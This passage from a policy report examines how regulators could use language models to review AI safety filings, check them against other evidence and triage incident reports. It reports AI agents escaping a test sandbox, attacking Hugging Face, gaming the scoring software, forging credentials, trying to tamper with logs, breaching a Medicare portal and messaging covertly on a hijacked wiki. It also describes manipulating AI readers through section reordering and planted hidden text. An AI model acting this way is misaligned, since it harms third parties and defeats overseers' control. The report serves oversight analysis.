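Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies draft filings so that AI models will miss or play down unwelcome information. The article doesn't name these companies or estimate how many there are. It also describes a University of Chicago class in which Bradford Levy has students bias a model's reading of a company report by reordering its sections without changing the wording. The method relies on some models giving less weight to the middle of a long document. Other students then try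 to undo the bias.

Length alone can have a similar effect. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, inserted one specific risk, such as a large settlement payment, into the filings of 12 companies and asked a model whether to sell the shares. In a 2,000-token extract, the risk raised the probability of "sell" by 3.2 percentage points. This increase shrank as the researchers added unrelated text, and it became indistinguishable from noise somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Yet at 128,000 tokens the model could still report the risk correctly for all 12 companies when asked directly. With more capable models, the increase persisted in longer texts.

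This complicates the advice to give a model the whole document. The full text helps the model find a passage, but the model may then not use that passage in an overall judgement. It could quote a developer's admission that a safeguard failed and still rank the filing as low priority. Asking the model to reason for longer didn't help, and summarising the document in chunks removed the effect because the summaries omitted the risk. A short, structured restatement of the relevant facts immediately before the question raised the effect to 8.5 points at full length. A regulator can similarly collect the answers to its checklist and place them next to any question about priority. It can also delete a damaging passage from a test copy and see whether the ranking changes.

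Flattering wording can also raise the scores that language models give. In *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), one language model rewrote companies' climate disclosures and another scored the results. Weak disclosures gained the most. Some edits were slight, such as changing "lower" emissions to "significantly lower" in a target, but the model also often presented planned actions as completed. Asking what a developer has done, when it did it and where the result can be found is a better defence than asking for an overall score.

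Models can also repeat a conclusion stated in the document. In an example from *Fin-Bias* (2026), a model reading an analyst's report on a company tended to follow the analyst's rating, but it gave a different rating once the researchers deleted the analyst's. A system card that opens by declaring the model's risks acceptable could influence a reviewing model in the same way. Reviewers can remove such statements before asking for a judgement, then restore them to check the developer's claims.

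The crudest method is to plant text addressed to the automated reader where a person is unlikely to see it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested this on systems that review scientific papers and found them susceptible to different degrees. Regulators should screen every file before a model reads it, for instance by comparing the extracted text with images of the pages. A person should check any mismatch, since faulty conversion can also cause one.

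The evidence of manipulation is mixed. *More Than Human* studied earnings calls from 2015 to 2024 and found that AI-written language was more positive but didn't appear to help managers mislead investors. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead used less of it.

Companies may also respond by disclosing less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* found that after ChatGPT appeared, companies whose filings were processed more heavily by AI reduced their voluntary disclosures. The paper attributes this partly to AI errors, which make it easier to withhold information because users can't tell whether the company left it out or the software made a mistake. If AI developers responded the same way, regulators would be most likely to lose the information that developers publish beyond the legal minimum.

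Frontier developers are better placed to adapt their filings to review by language models than any company in these studies, because they build the models. If an agency used a developer's own model, that developer could test drafts of its framework on it until the answers were favorable. The agency should still publish its list of required elements, since a developer that follows the list will produce a more complete document. It can keep its prompts private and change them, even if it tells developers which vendor will process their filings.

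### Securities analysts have outcomes to test against

All the strongest results in this field depend on knowing what later happened to the companies. Cohen and colleagues could test their scores against share prices and bankruptcies, and Loughran and McDonald could check their word lists against companies accused of accounting fraud. *What Are You Saying*, by Nerissa Brown, Brooke Elliott and Richard Crowley, used later restatements and amended filings to identify which annual reports had been wrong. Adding the topics each report discussed improved detection of misreporting by as much as 59% over models based on common financial and stylistic measures. The researchers worked with more than 3 billion words of filings, according to Gies College of Business (2019).

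No share price or equivalent measure responds to the quality of an AI safety framework. Many frontier developers are private companies or small parts of large ones, and investors may care more about sales than safety. No rule requires a developer to restate a risk assessment that proves wrong. Incident reports are the closest substitute, but they are few and largely confidential, and they depend on the developer noticing and reporting the event. A developer that monitors its models closely may report more incidents than a careless one, so a program trained to predict reports could learn to flag the more careful developer.

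The harms that frameworks address are also rare. A year without a catastrophe could result from excellent safeguards or from poor safeguards and luck, so the agency would learn almost nothing from it about whether its software had ranked the frameworks correctly.

An agency can record more modest outcomes, such as whether a developer conceded a gap when asked, whether a formal request for information confirmed a suspicion, and, in Illinois from 2028, whether an auditor found the same problem. It should also follow up a random sample of the filings that the software didn't flag. Otherwise its records, like the SEC's examinations, would miss problems in unflagged filings.

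## Comparing disclosures with releases, outside evaluations and public statements

A filing can contain every required element in specific terms and still conflict with what the developer did. The third level of question, consistency, is whether a filing agrees with other evidence, such as a model's release date, its system card, an outside evaluator's results or a chief executive's post. A conflict doesn't show which source is wrong, so this comparison produces questions for the developer rather than findings of a violation.

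### From dated claims to possible conflicts

The comparison has five steps:

1. A language model extracts every claim that other evidence could contradict, with its exact wording, date and conditions. It labels each one a commitment, a statement of fact or a promotional claim.
2. Software builds a timeline for each model, covering internal use, previews, public release, updates, the publication of each document, and the framework in force on each date.
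3. The language model links each claim to evidence about the same model, version and period.
4. It sorts each pair into "supported", "conflicting", "not comparable" or "no evidence". For a conflict, it quotes both passages and suggests what could explain the difference.
5. An official checks the conflicts and asks the developer about those that remain.

The second step requires care with dates. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had begun monitoring internally deployed models "such as GPT-5.3-Codex five months ago". Software can convert "five months ago" to about September 2025, but the sentence doesn't establish when staff first used GPT-5.3-Codex.

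Internal use belongs in the timeline because some commitments apply before release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. After OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI had rated its newest model at the time, GPT-5.6, one level lower, at High. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. An official comparing these dates would ask how OpenAI had classified the experimental models in July, and would need OpenAI's internal records to find out.

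### A manual precedent: the White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. They used an AI search service to find extra documents but read the sources themselves. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, with a source and a quotation for each.

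The average company met 53% of the indicators, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Before discussion, the two scorers agreed on 75.6% of the combinations. They would have agreed on about half by chance, so kappa is roughly 0.51. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. People can reasonably differ on whether a company has "empowered" its trust and safety team, and a language model would have no better basis for deciding.

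A regulator would need to change two of the scoring rules. One gave companies a point for supporting evidence even when other evidence contradicted it, but a consistency check has to collect evidence on both sides. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detecting child sexual exploitation.

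Companies whose models produce neither audio nor images also got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. The average for this commitment was 92.2% across all 16 companies but 83.9% for the eight whose models do produce them. Marking the other companies "not applicable" would have avoided the difference.

Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves. A score of zero therefore means they found no public evidence that the company kept its commitment, not that the company broke it.

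### xAI: a late card and a broken limit

A release without its documentation is the easiest conflict to find. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, xAI and other developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities and be open about risk assessments. On 17 July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety testing. xAI did later produce a model card for Grok 4, since another of its cards, dated 26 August, refers to it. A simple script that checks for a card on the day of each release would have caught the gap. It should also record when the card appears, because a finding of "no card" from mid-July was out of date by late August.

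The August document, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), exposed a more serious conflict. According to Gallagher, xAI had published a framework a week earlier that ruled out deploying a model if it lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, which measures how often a model contradicts its own beliefs. In the card, xAI reported that the model lied 71.9% of the time.

xAI wrote that this posed no serious concern because it didn't expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater risk when a model acts as an agent. A LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, points out that xAI never directly acknowledged exceeding its own limit. California couldn't have acted, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026.

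A language model could easily have found this conflict, since both documents were public and used the same test. But it could also misread such figures. Gallagher gives a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, an "honesty rate" of 49%, "just below the threshold", though the context shows that she means dishonesty. A language model that took the words literally might calculate a dishonesty rate of 51% and report another breach.

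### GPT-5.3-Codex: a dispute about one phrase

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that this rating also required safeguards to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied breaking the law.

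The conflict is visible in OpenAI's own documentation. In the introduction to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards". Much later, in a note on internal deployment in the online version, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no evidence that the model had this ability.

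Several outside readers, including Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, is more useful evidence because it predates the dispute. It interpreted High cyber capability as triggering misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but added "probably". This supports The Midas Project's reading as the natural one, though the "probably" gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the text was unclear. The Midas Project also argues that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

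Even on OpenAI's reading, the decision depended on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI wrote that results on simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. Neither observation proves that the model had enough autonomy to require the safeguards, but an official would want to know how OpenAI weighed them.

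A language model could have found all of these passages on the day of release if someone had asked it to list everything in the card about how long the new model could work unaided, but it couldn't have settled what the framework required. In February, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the state appears to have announced no finding on the allegation since.

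### Missing risk tiers: twelve gaps or three?

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under SB 53. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence, chemical and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In September The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI hadn't assigned the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra a risk tier in any category.

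OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach.

Three models and four categories make twelve missing ratings, which software could find by searching the system cards for the word "tier". Most of them matter less than the count suggests:

- The new framework defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, so OpenAI had none to assign. That removes three.
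- The second tier for biological and chemical threats has almost the same wording as the old framework's High level, and the cyber tiers also closely resemble the old levels. A reader can roughly translate the old ratings into the new tiers, which accounts for six.
- The old framework doesn't assess loss of control, according to The Midas Project, so the remaining three ratings have no substitute.

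The legal question is less clear than in Forlini's summary, where OpenAI commits to assigning a tier to each new model. In the framework, OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting. It doesn't expressly promise to publish the tiers. But it does state, without the qualification "where appropriate and practicable", that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a risk. An official could therefore ask to see the loss-of-control ratings even if OpenAI had no duty to publish them.

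The two OpenAI disputes concern different documents. Checking GPT-6 Astra only against the Preparedness Framework would miss the tiers, and checking GPT-5.3-Codex against the new framework would mean applying rules that didn't exist yet.

### Comparing a developer's summary with the evaluator's report

When outsiders test a model, an official needs to know which version they tested, for how long and with what access, and whether the developer's summary matches the testers' own report. The table covers the first three points for OpenAI's account of the outside tests on GPT-5.3-Codex.

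| Evaluator | Version | Time or effort | Access | Result, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Irregular** | Near-final | Up to 1,000 turns per challenge | Web search; approval prompts and sandbox switched off | Solved 86% of network attacks, 72% of exploit challenges and 53% of evasion challenges |
| **Apollo Research** | Near-final | Not stated | Not stated | Strong at sabotage when instructed; covert deception rare but not absent |
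| **UK AI Security Institute** | Early access, plus an unnamed model with OpenAI's safety monitor | About 10 hours of manual attacks | Monitor set to block harmful answers | Found a universal jailbreak |
| **CAISI** | Early access | Staff time not stated | Ran its own tests and searched real software for flaws | Found new bugs |

OpenAI doesn't state that any of the four tested exactly the version it released. Reviewers also need to check which models were used in OpenAI's own red-teaming. The card reports 3,526 hours of attacks on the safety monitor, but the testers used earlier models, from GPT-5.2-thinking to GPT-5.2-Codex. Software that matched evidence by page title would wrongly count those hours as tests of GPT-5.3-Codex.

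The British result also casts doubt on OpenAI's conclusion. A *universal jailbreak* is a method of getting past safeguards that works on many different requests. OpenAI's testers found six complete ones in 1,375 hours, or about 230 hours each, while the UK institute needed about 10 hours. OpenAI took its testers' result as evidence that bypassing the monitor requires a lot of effort, and gave the difficulty of finding such jailbreaks as its main reason for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

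The comparison is inexact because the institute's method worked on 78% of test requests with up to 200 attempts at each, while OpenAI's testers had to meet a different standard. OpenAI also noted that skilled teams succeeded faster. But skilled attackers matter most for this risk, so a regulator should ask why OpenAI gave more weight to the slower result.

Apollo's warning is also relevant to the dispute over safeguards. According to OpenAI, Apollo noted that the model's improved ability to sabotage AI research may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model being unable to do harm. OpenAI's case for leaving out the extra safeguards relied partly on the model's lack of autonomy. A language model could connect these two passages, but a specialist would need to judge how far sabotage in short, simulated tasks is evidence of long-range autonomy.

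All of this comes from OpenAI. An official needs the evaluators' own reports to check whether OpenAI left out an unfavourable result or a caveat. The EU's Code requires developers to attach available evaluators' reports to the Model Report, so the AI Office should often have both documents. California receives only the developer's summary unless the evaluator publishes its report. One publicly available pair is Anthropic's risk report and METR's October 2026 review of one of its sections.

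Given both the evaluator's report and the developer's summary, a language model can list every result and limitation in the report and look for each in the summary. It should start from the report because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the worst finding.

### Conflicts that disappear on inspection, and some that don't

One product name can cover several models. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done more safety tests. A week later Google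 released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because the same model can also score higher when it is allowed to reason for longer. The difference may not matter for the commitment, because the framework's trigger is an increase in performance. Software could have flagged a 53-point jump on the day of the update without any information about which model produced it.

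Staged releases cause false alarms about dates. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and the full model in July. When it published the GPT-5.3-Codex card, it had not yet offered the model through its API, which lets other companies' software use the model, and it described one safeguard for API customers in the future tense. A timeline therefore needs a separate entry for each stage and channel. Otherwise, software that checks the timeline may report a safeguard as missing before the developer has opened the channel that the safeguard protects.

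Test settings can also turn a pass into a failure. In its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI judged the model to be low risk overall. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for its cloud customers, gives a dishonesty rate on MASK of 47% with reasoning and 63% without. The model is below xAI's 50% limit only when it uses reasoning. Both figures can be correct, so the result depends on whether xAI's limit applies to every mode that customers can use.

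In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86% on network attacks, while the older GPT-5.2-thinking scored 100%. Irregular ran the older model with different supporting software, so the lower score doesn't necessarily show a decline. Language models should treat two results as comparable only if the version, test, settings and scoring method match.

Public statements are often worded less carefully than disclosures. Fortune (2026) reported that when GPT-5.3-Codex came out, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached this level and was treating it as High as a precaution. The difference has little practical effect, because OpenAI's framework requires the same safeguards in both cases.

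A promise made outside the framework needs a different label. In April 2025, OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework but not the promises in its blog posts, and OpenAI decides which of its releases to call "frontier". A regulator should still record such promises, because a broken one is a good reason to question the developer.

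Public assurances can also have legal consequences. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over safety claims he calls deceptive, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, yet learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it days later. These allegations are unproven. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, not SB 53.

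The case also shows that an investigation can go beyond comparing public texts. The attorney general had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state complains that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

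### How accurately software finds contradictions

Nobody appears to have published accuracy figures for language models that look for contradictions across AI safety filings. The closest evidence comes from the older privacy tools. PoliCheck was usually right when it reported that an app did something its policy denied, whereas in a later test of PolicyLint, every contradiction it reported within a policy was false. The samples are small and neither tool used a modern language model, but the difference makes sense because a record of what an app sent is fairly clear evidence, while two sentences in a policy may seem to conflict only because they cover different situations.

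Contradictions between numbers are a better target for software because arithmetic can often settle them. In the White House study, Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results. Each of the 16 companies could earn up to three points. Eleven earned none and the three highest scorers earned two each, so the other two must have earned one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%, which matches the abstract. A language model could spot the mismatch, and ordinary code could then calculate the correct figure.

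Contradictions in prose are also harder to detect in long documents, because a model may find a passage but fail to use it in an overall judgement, as Liu and Liu showed. An agency can therefore extract the claims first, then show the reviewing model two passages at a time, each labelled with the developer's model, version, date and test settings. It should not give the reviewing model a whole system card and ask whether anything in it is inconsistent.

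## Sorting incident reports by urgency

An incident report may arrive while people are still in danger, so an agency has to decide quickly who should read it, which laws apply and what to ask the developer. The agency may have few people to do this. The EU unit that enforces the rules had 36 staff in August 2026, according to The Next Web. A language model can do the initial sorting within minutes, but the legal definitions are harder to apply than they look.

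### What counts as a reportable incident

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
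- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is wider and has no numerical threshold. It covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches. According to the law firm Freshfields, draft EU guidance treats a disruption as irreversible if, for example, it destroys essential records such as patient data. The guidance also limits reporting of fundamental rights violations to serious ones that affect many people.

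In the EU and California, the reporting deadline depends on the kind of harm, so software that misclassifies the harm may also assign the wrong deadline.

### The Hugging Face attack under each definition

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much can remain unclear about an incident even when it is unusually well documented. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest chronology. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent, a running copy of a model with its own task, was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer. Instead, the agents left each other messages in a shared service for installing software and used that service to reach the internet.

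On 10 July an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials. Over the next two days agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and collected more credentials, looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on any of the test's tasks. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting the cheat, and also tried to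 tamper with logs.

The table applies the state definition to these facts.

| Part of the definition | Relevant facts | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Death, injury or $1 billion in damage** | None reported | Not met |
| **Deception to subvert controls or monitoring** | Agents forged administrator credentials and tried to tamper with logs | Unclear in July; probably met on the August evidence |
| **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit it** | The test measured hacking on set tasks, not escape or deception | Probably met |
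| **Materially increased catastrophic risk** | Agents attacked a real company without human direction, but did limited damage | Unclear |

Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that the law arguably didn't require a report. They didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, but later evidence has largely settled that question. Their doubt about catastrophic risk is harder to resolve. They argue that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential harm, and that this event fell far short of mass injury. OpenAI has since called the event a "warning shot" and written that current capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. These statements support the case for reporting, but they don't show a risk on the scale the statute describes.

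Only California's law was in force. Its 15-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have fallen on 4 August, about three weeks before OpenAI and METR published the evidence on deception.

In the EU, the dispute is about whether the AI Act covers the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident at all. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably wasn't, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't extend to real-world testing, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how it applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems.

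The answer may depend on which model took which actions. An internal research model led the attack, but OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol agents also reproduced an exploit and copied private data into a public dataset. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. An official should therefore ask for a separate account of each model's actions and ask whether each model was on the EU market at the time. If the event counts as a cybersecurity breach, the Code's five-day period, counted from 20 July, would have ended on 25 July.

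### A triage procedure

A regulator could sort each report in seven steps:

1. Extract the facts. The model lists what happened, to whom, which models were involved and whether they were on the market, with a quotation for each fact. It records separately when the event began, when anyone at the developer first noticed it and when the developer understood it.
2. Test the facts against every part of every definition. The allowed answers are "met", "not met", "fact missing" and "law unclear".
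3. Turn each missing fact into a question for the developer.
4. Estimate severity separately from reportability. The main questions are whether the harm is continuing, how many people or systems it affects and whether the model is still running.
5. Link the report to earlier ones about the same event, including reports to other authorities.
6. Set a deadline. Until someone settles the category, use the shortest one that could apply.
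7. Send the report to a named person. The software may move a report up the queue but never close it.

The separate dates in step 1 matter because a developer and a regulator may disagree about when discovery occurred. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. If that alert counts as discovery, California's 15-day period would have ended on 12 July, while the attack was still under way. However, the attack on Hugging Face had not yet happened in June, so nobody could have reported it then.

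OpenAI's staff were also doing triage, and they made two mistakes that a regulator could repeat. They judged the alert in June on its own, and the people who handled a related outage on 5 July didn't know what their colleagues had seen in May. Linking reports reduces the risk of the second mistake. For the first, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity by default after the most severe alerts, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The draft EU guidance has a similar default for developers, who should file a first report if they can't tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible.

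For step 3, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends asking for activity logs, system documentation, and details of the tools the agent could use. The logs can include the agent's written reasoning. In this case, one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", which is relevant to intent and would be missing from a brief summary. State law requires little more than a date and a brief summary, so Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to demand the rest.

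### Why "not enough information" must be an allowed answer

The best evidence on this comes from hospitals, which must also decide whether an event meets a legal definition. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 5,074 invented cases under Minnesota's rules, which list 29 kinds of reportable event.

The researchers first broke each rule into conditions and the facts that would satisfy them, and people checked the result. A language model then wrote a report around each set of facts, using realistic details from Japanese hospital incidents. In 3,455 cases the report was complete. In 1,362 the researchers withheld a decisive fact, which the tested model could get by querying a second model that had the record. In the other 257 the facts were complete but the rules either did not cover the case or contradicted each other, so the right answer was "uncertain".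 Two patient-safety experts reviewed 90 cases and agreed with the intended answer in 87.

The table shows how often six of the models reached the right verdict.

| Model | Complete | Fact missing | Rules unclear | Unclear cases called reportable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 98.6% | 92.4% | 65.4% | 23.7% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 97.8% | 91.9% | 66.5% | 32.3% |
| **GPT-5** | 97.0% | 88.7% | 7.8% | 72.4% |
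| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 95.8% | 89.9% | 56.8% | 40.1% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 92.4% | 70.0% | 37.7% | 54.9% |
| **MedGemma 27B** | 60.3% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 98.4% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performed almost equally well on complete reports, but GPT-5 hardly ever flagged cases where the rules were unclear. Its overall accuracy was still 90.2% because these cases make up only 5% of the benchmark. They may be much more common under the AI laws, which few agencies have interpreted yet, so an agency should check the column for unclear cases before the overall score.

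The middle column also makes the models look better than they are, because a model can guess correctly without asking. GPT-5 asked no questions in 26.2% of the cases with a missing fact, but got only 11.3% of all such cases wrong, so it must have guessed correctly in more than half of the cases where it didn't ask. DeepSeek-R1, an open model that an agency could run on its own machines, asked no questions in 46.2% of these cases. The three models trained for medicine did worst and asked almost no questions.

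When the models were wrong about unclear cases, they mostly answered "reportable". This is the safer error, but it hides whether the official needs to call the developer about a missing fact or ask a lawyer to resolve an unclear rule. For the Hugging Face attack in July, the official would have needed to ask the developer whether the agents had hidden their actions, and a lawyer what "materially increased catastrophic risk" meant.

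PSEBench's cases are tidier than real reports, which contain errors and abbreviations. Also, the model that answered questions always had the facts in the record, but a developer in the middle of an incident may not have the facts.

### Linking reports of the same event

One event can produce a first report, several updates, filings in other jurisdictions and dozens of news articles. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested software that links such texts, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection in which editors had sorted 3,805 reports into 815 incidents. The software converts each text into numbers that represent its meaning, then ranks the known incidents by similarity to a new report. On 475 test items, adding full descriptions to titles improved the ranking measures by 15 to 25 percentage points on average.

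A ranking of possible matches always puts some past incident at the top, even if the event is new. For a regulator, wrongly merging a new incident with an old one is more dangerous than missing a match, so the software should suggest matches and a person should confirm them. Reports with different numbers can still describe the same incident. In one of the database's examples, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent. According to one headline, 24 workers were sent to hospital, and according to another, 54 needed treatment.

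Failing to link related reports can badly distort incident counts. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. A language model found 77 matching entries for 2025 in a database run by the OECD. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained. In the AI Incident Database, 12 entries for 2025 produced an estimate of between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, almost all of it from two entries about broad patterns.

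Mengesha and colleagues also compared their model's choices with those of a human panel on two questions. The model differed from the panelists no more than the panelists differed from each other, but the researchers describe this as a sanity check, because two questions are far too few to show that the model is as good as a person. Their framework also allows "unclassifiable" as a result, and they reached that result when they asked whether AI-assisted cyberattacks were becoming more harmful.

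### How news differs from developers' own reports

News articles often provide the first account of an incident, but they cover different things from a filing. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used language models to study how companies and others respond to incidents. It drew on 9,705 entries from three databases, each represented by one media article, and classified the responses in 6,893 of them. Between 77% and 81% of these, depending on the database, included lawsuits, restrictions, financial measures, denials or similar responses that an existing list of safety measures didn't cover. The study records what the articles reported, not whether companies did what they announced. A regulator's software should therefore label each corrective measure as promised, completed or confirmed.

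Differing accounts of the Hugging Face attack could also mislead a model. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) reports that OpenAI became aware of the issue only after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first notice that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Both can be true, since OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, three days after the disclosure. A model would wrongly report a contradiction if it took the first account to mean that OpenAI learned of the attack from the disclosure.

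The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts that number with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. OpenAI's first notice mentions two models but doesn't give the number of agents. The software needs separate fields for the number of models and the number of agents, because hundreds of agents can run on one model.

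Developers' accounts change too. On 21 July OpenAI described the more capable model as "pre-release". A week later it clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, which strengthens the argument that EU law didn't apply. It also disclosed that the agents had used accounts on four other services. Reviewers should therefore rerun the whole procedure after each update and keep the old answers for comparison.

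### Incidents that nobody reported

Triage can only sort what arrives. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails tabled in parliament:

- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of past runs.
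- On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public.
- Almost 36 hours later, staff noticed the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- On 15 September they confirmed the vulnerability.
- The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

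Software that read the inbox could have flagged the email within minutes, because the email described an AI model running instructions on a government server without a password. That would have saved a day and a half, and perhaps most of the nine days. It could not have shortened the 83 days between the breach and the email.

Comparing filings with other sources can reveal some missing reports. The software extracts the same facts from complaints, employees' reports, victims' announcements and news, then looks for a filing about the same event. If it finds none, an official asks the developer why. The developer may have a good reason, such as that the event fell below the legal threshold.

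A third OpenAI incident shows where this could help. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and exchanged messages there in about 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered it, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The European Commission has received a report but won't say when it arrived. No measurable harm is known, so it isn't clear that any of the Code's deadlines applied.

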